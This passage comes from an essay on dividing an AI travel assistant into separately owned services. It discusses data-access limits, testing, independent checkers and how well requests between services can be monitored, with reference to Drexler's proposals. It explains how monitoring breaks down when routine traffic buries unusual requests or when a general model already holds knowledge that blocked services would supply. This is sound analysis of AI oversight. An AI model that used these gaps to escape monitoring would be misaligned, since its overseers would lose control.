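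A misplaced boundary can also weaken limits on data access. If scheduling needs information from search for nearly every trip, customers will complain when the two exchange too little. The firms may respond by giving each service full access to the other's data, without anyone assessing whether that is safe. The constant traffic also makes monitoring harder. An inspector may be able to review three unusual requests to the payment service each day, but not 30,000 routine messages between search and scheduling.

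Claims about testing and containing faults depend on boundaries that follow function. Two firms can each test their own service thoroughly and still miss a fault that arises only when the services interact, as Pratt & Whitney's teams missed loads that their requirements document left out. Separate ownership can make this worse, because each firm may reasonably say that its own part met the specification.

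A checker has to understand the work it checks, so its task overlaps with the original one. Its independence depends on the two systems failing for different reasons, not on a functional boundary between them. For the travel assistant, a short conventional program that asks the customer to confirm the month by name would check the date better than a second AI agent from another firm.

Monitoring a system's requests to other services is less reliable with general models than Drexler's food example suggests. His argument assumes that a system lacks the abilities that other services provide. But a general model may have learned many of them before anyone gave it a job. Blocking its access to a chemistry service does not remove its knowledge of chemistry. Monitoring can still catch actions that require outside access, such as ordering materials or moving money.

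None of these boundaries guarantees that the whole assistant will behave well. If its overseer's goal is to sell as many trips as possible, the assistant can pursue that goal through search, payment and scheduling services that all work correctly and stay within their permissions.
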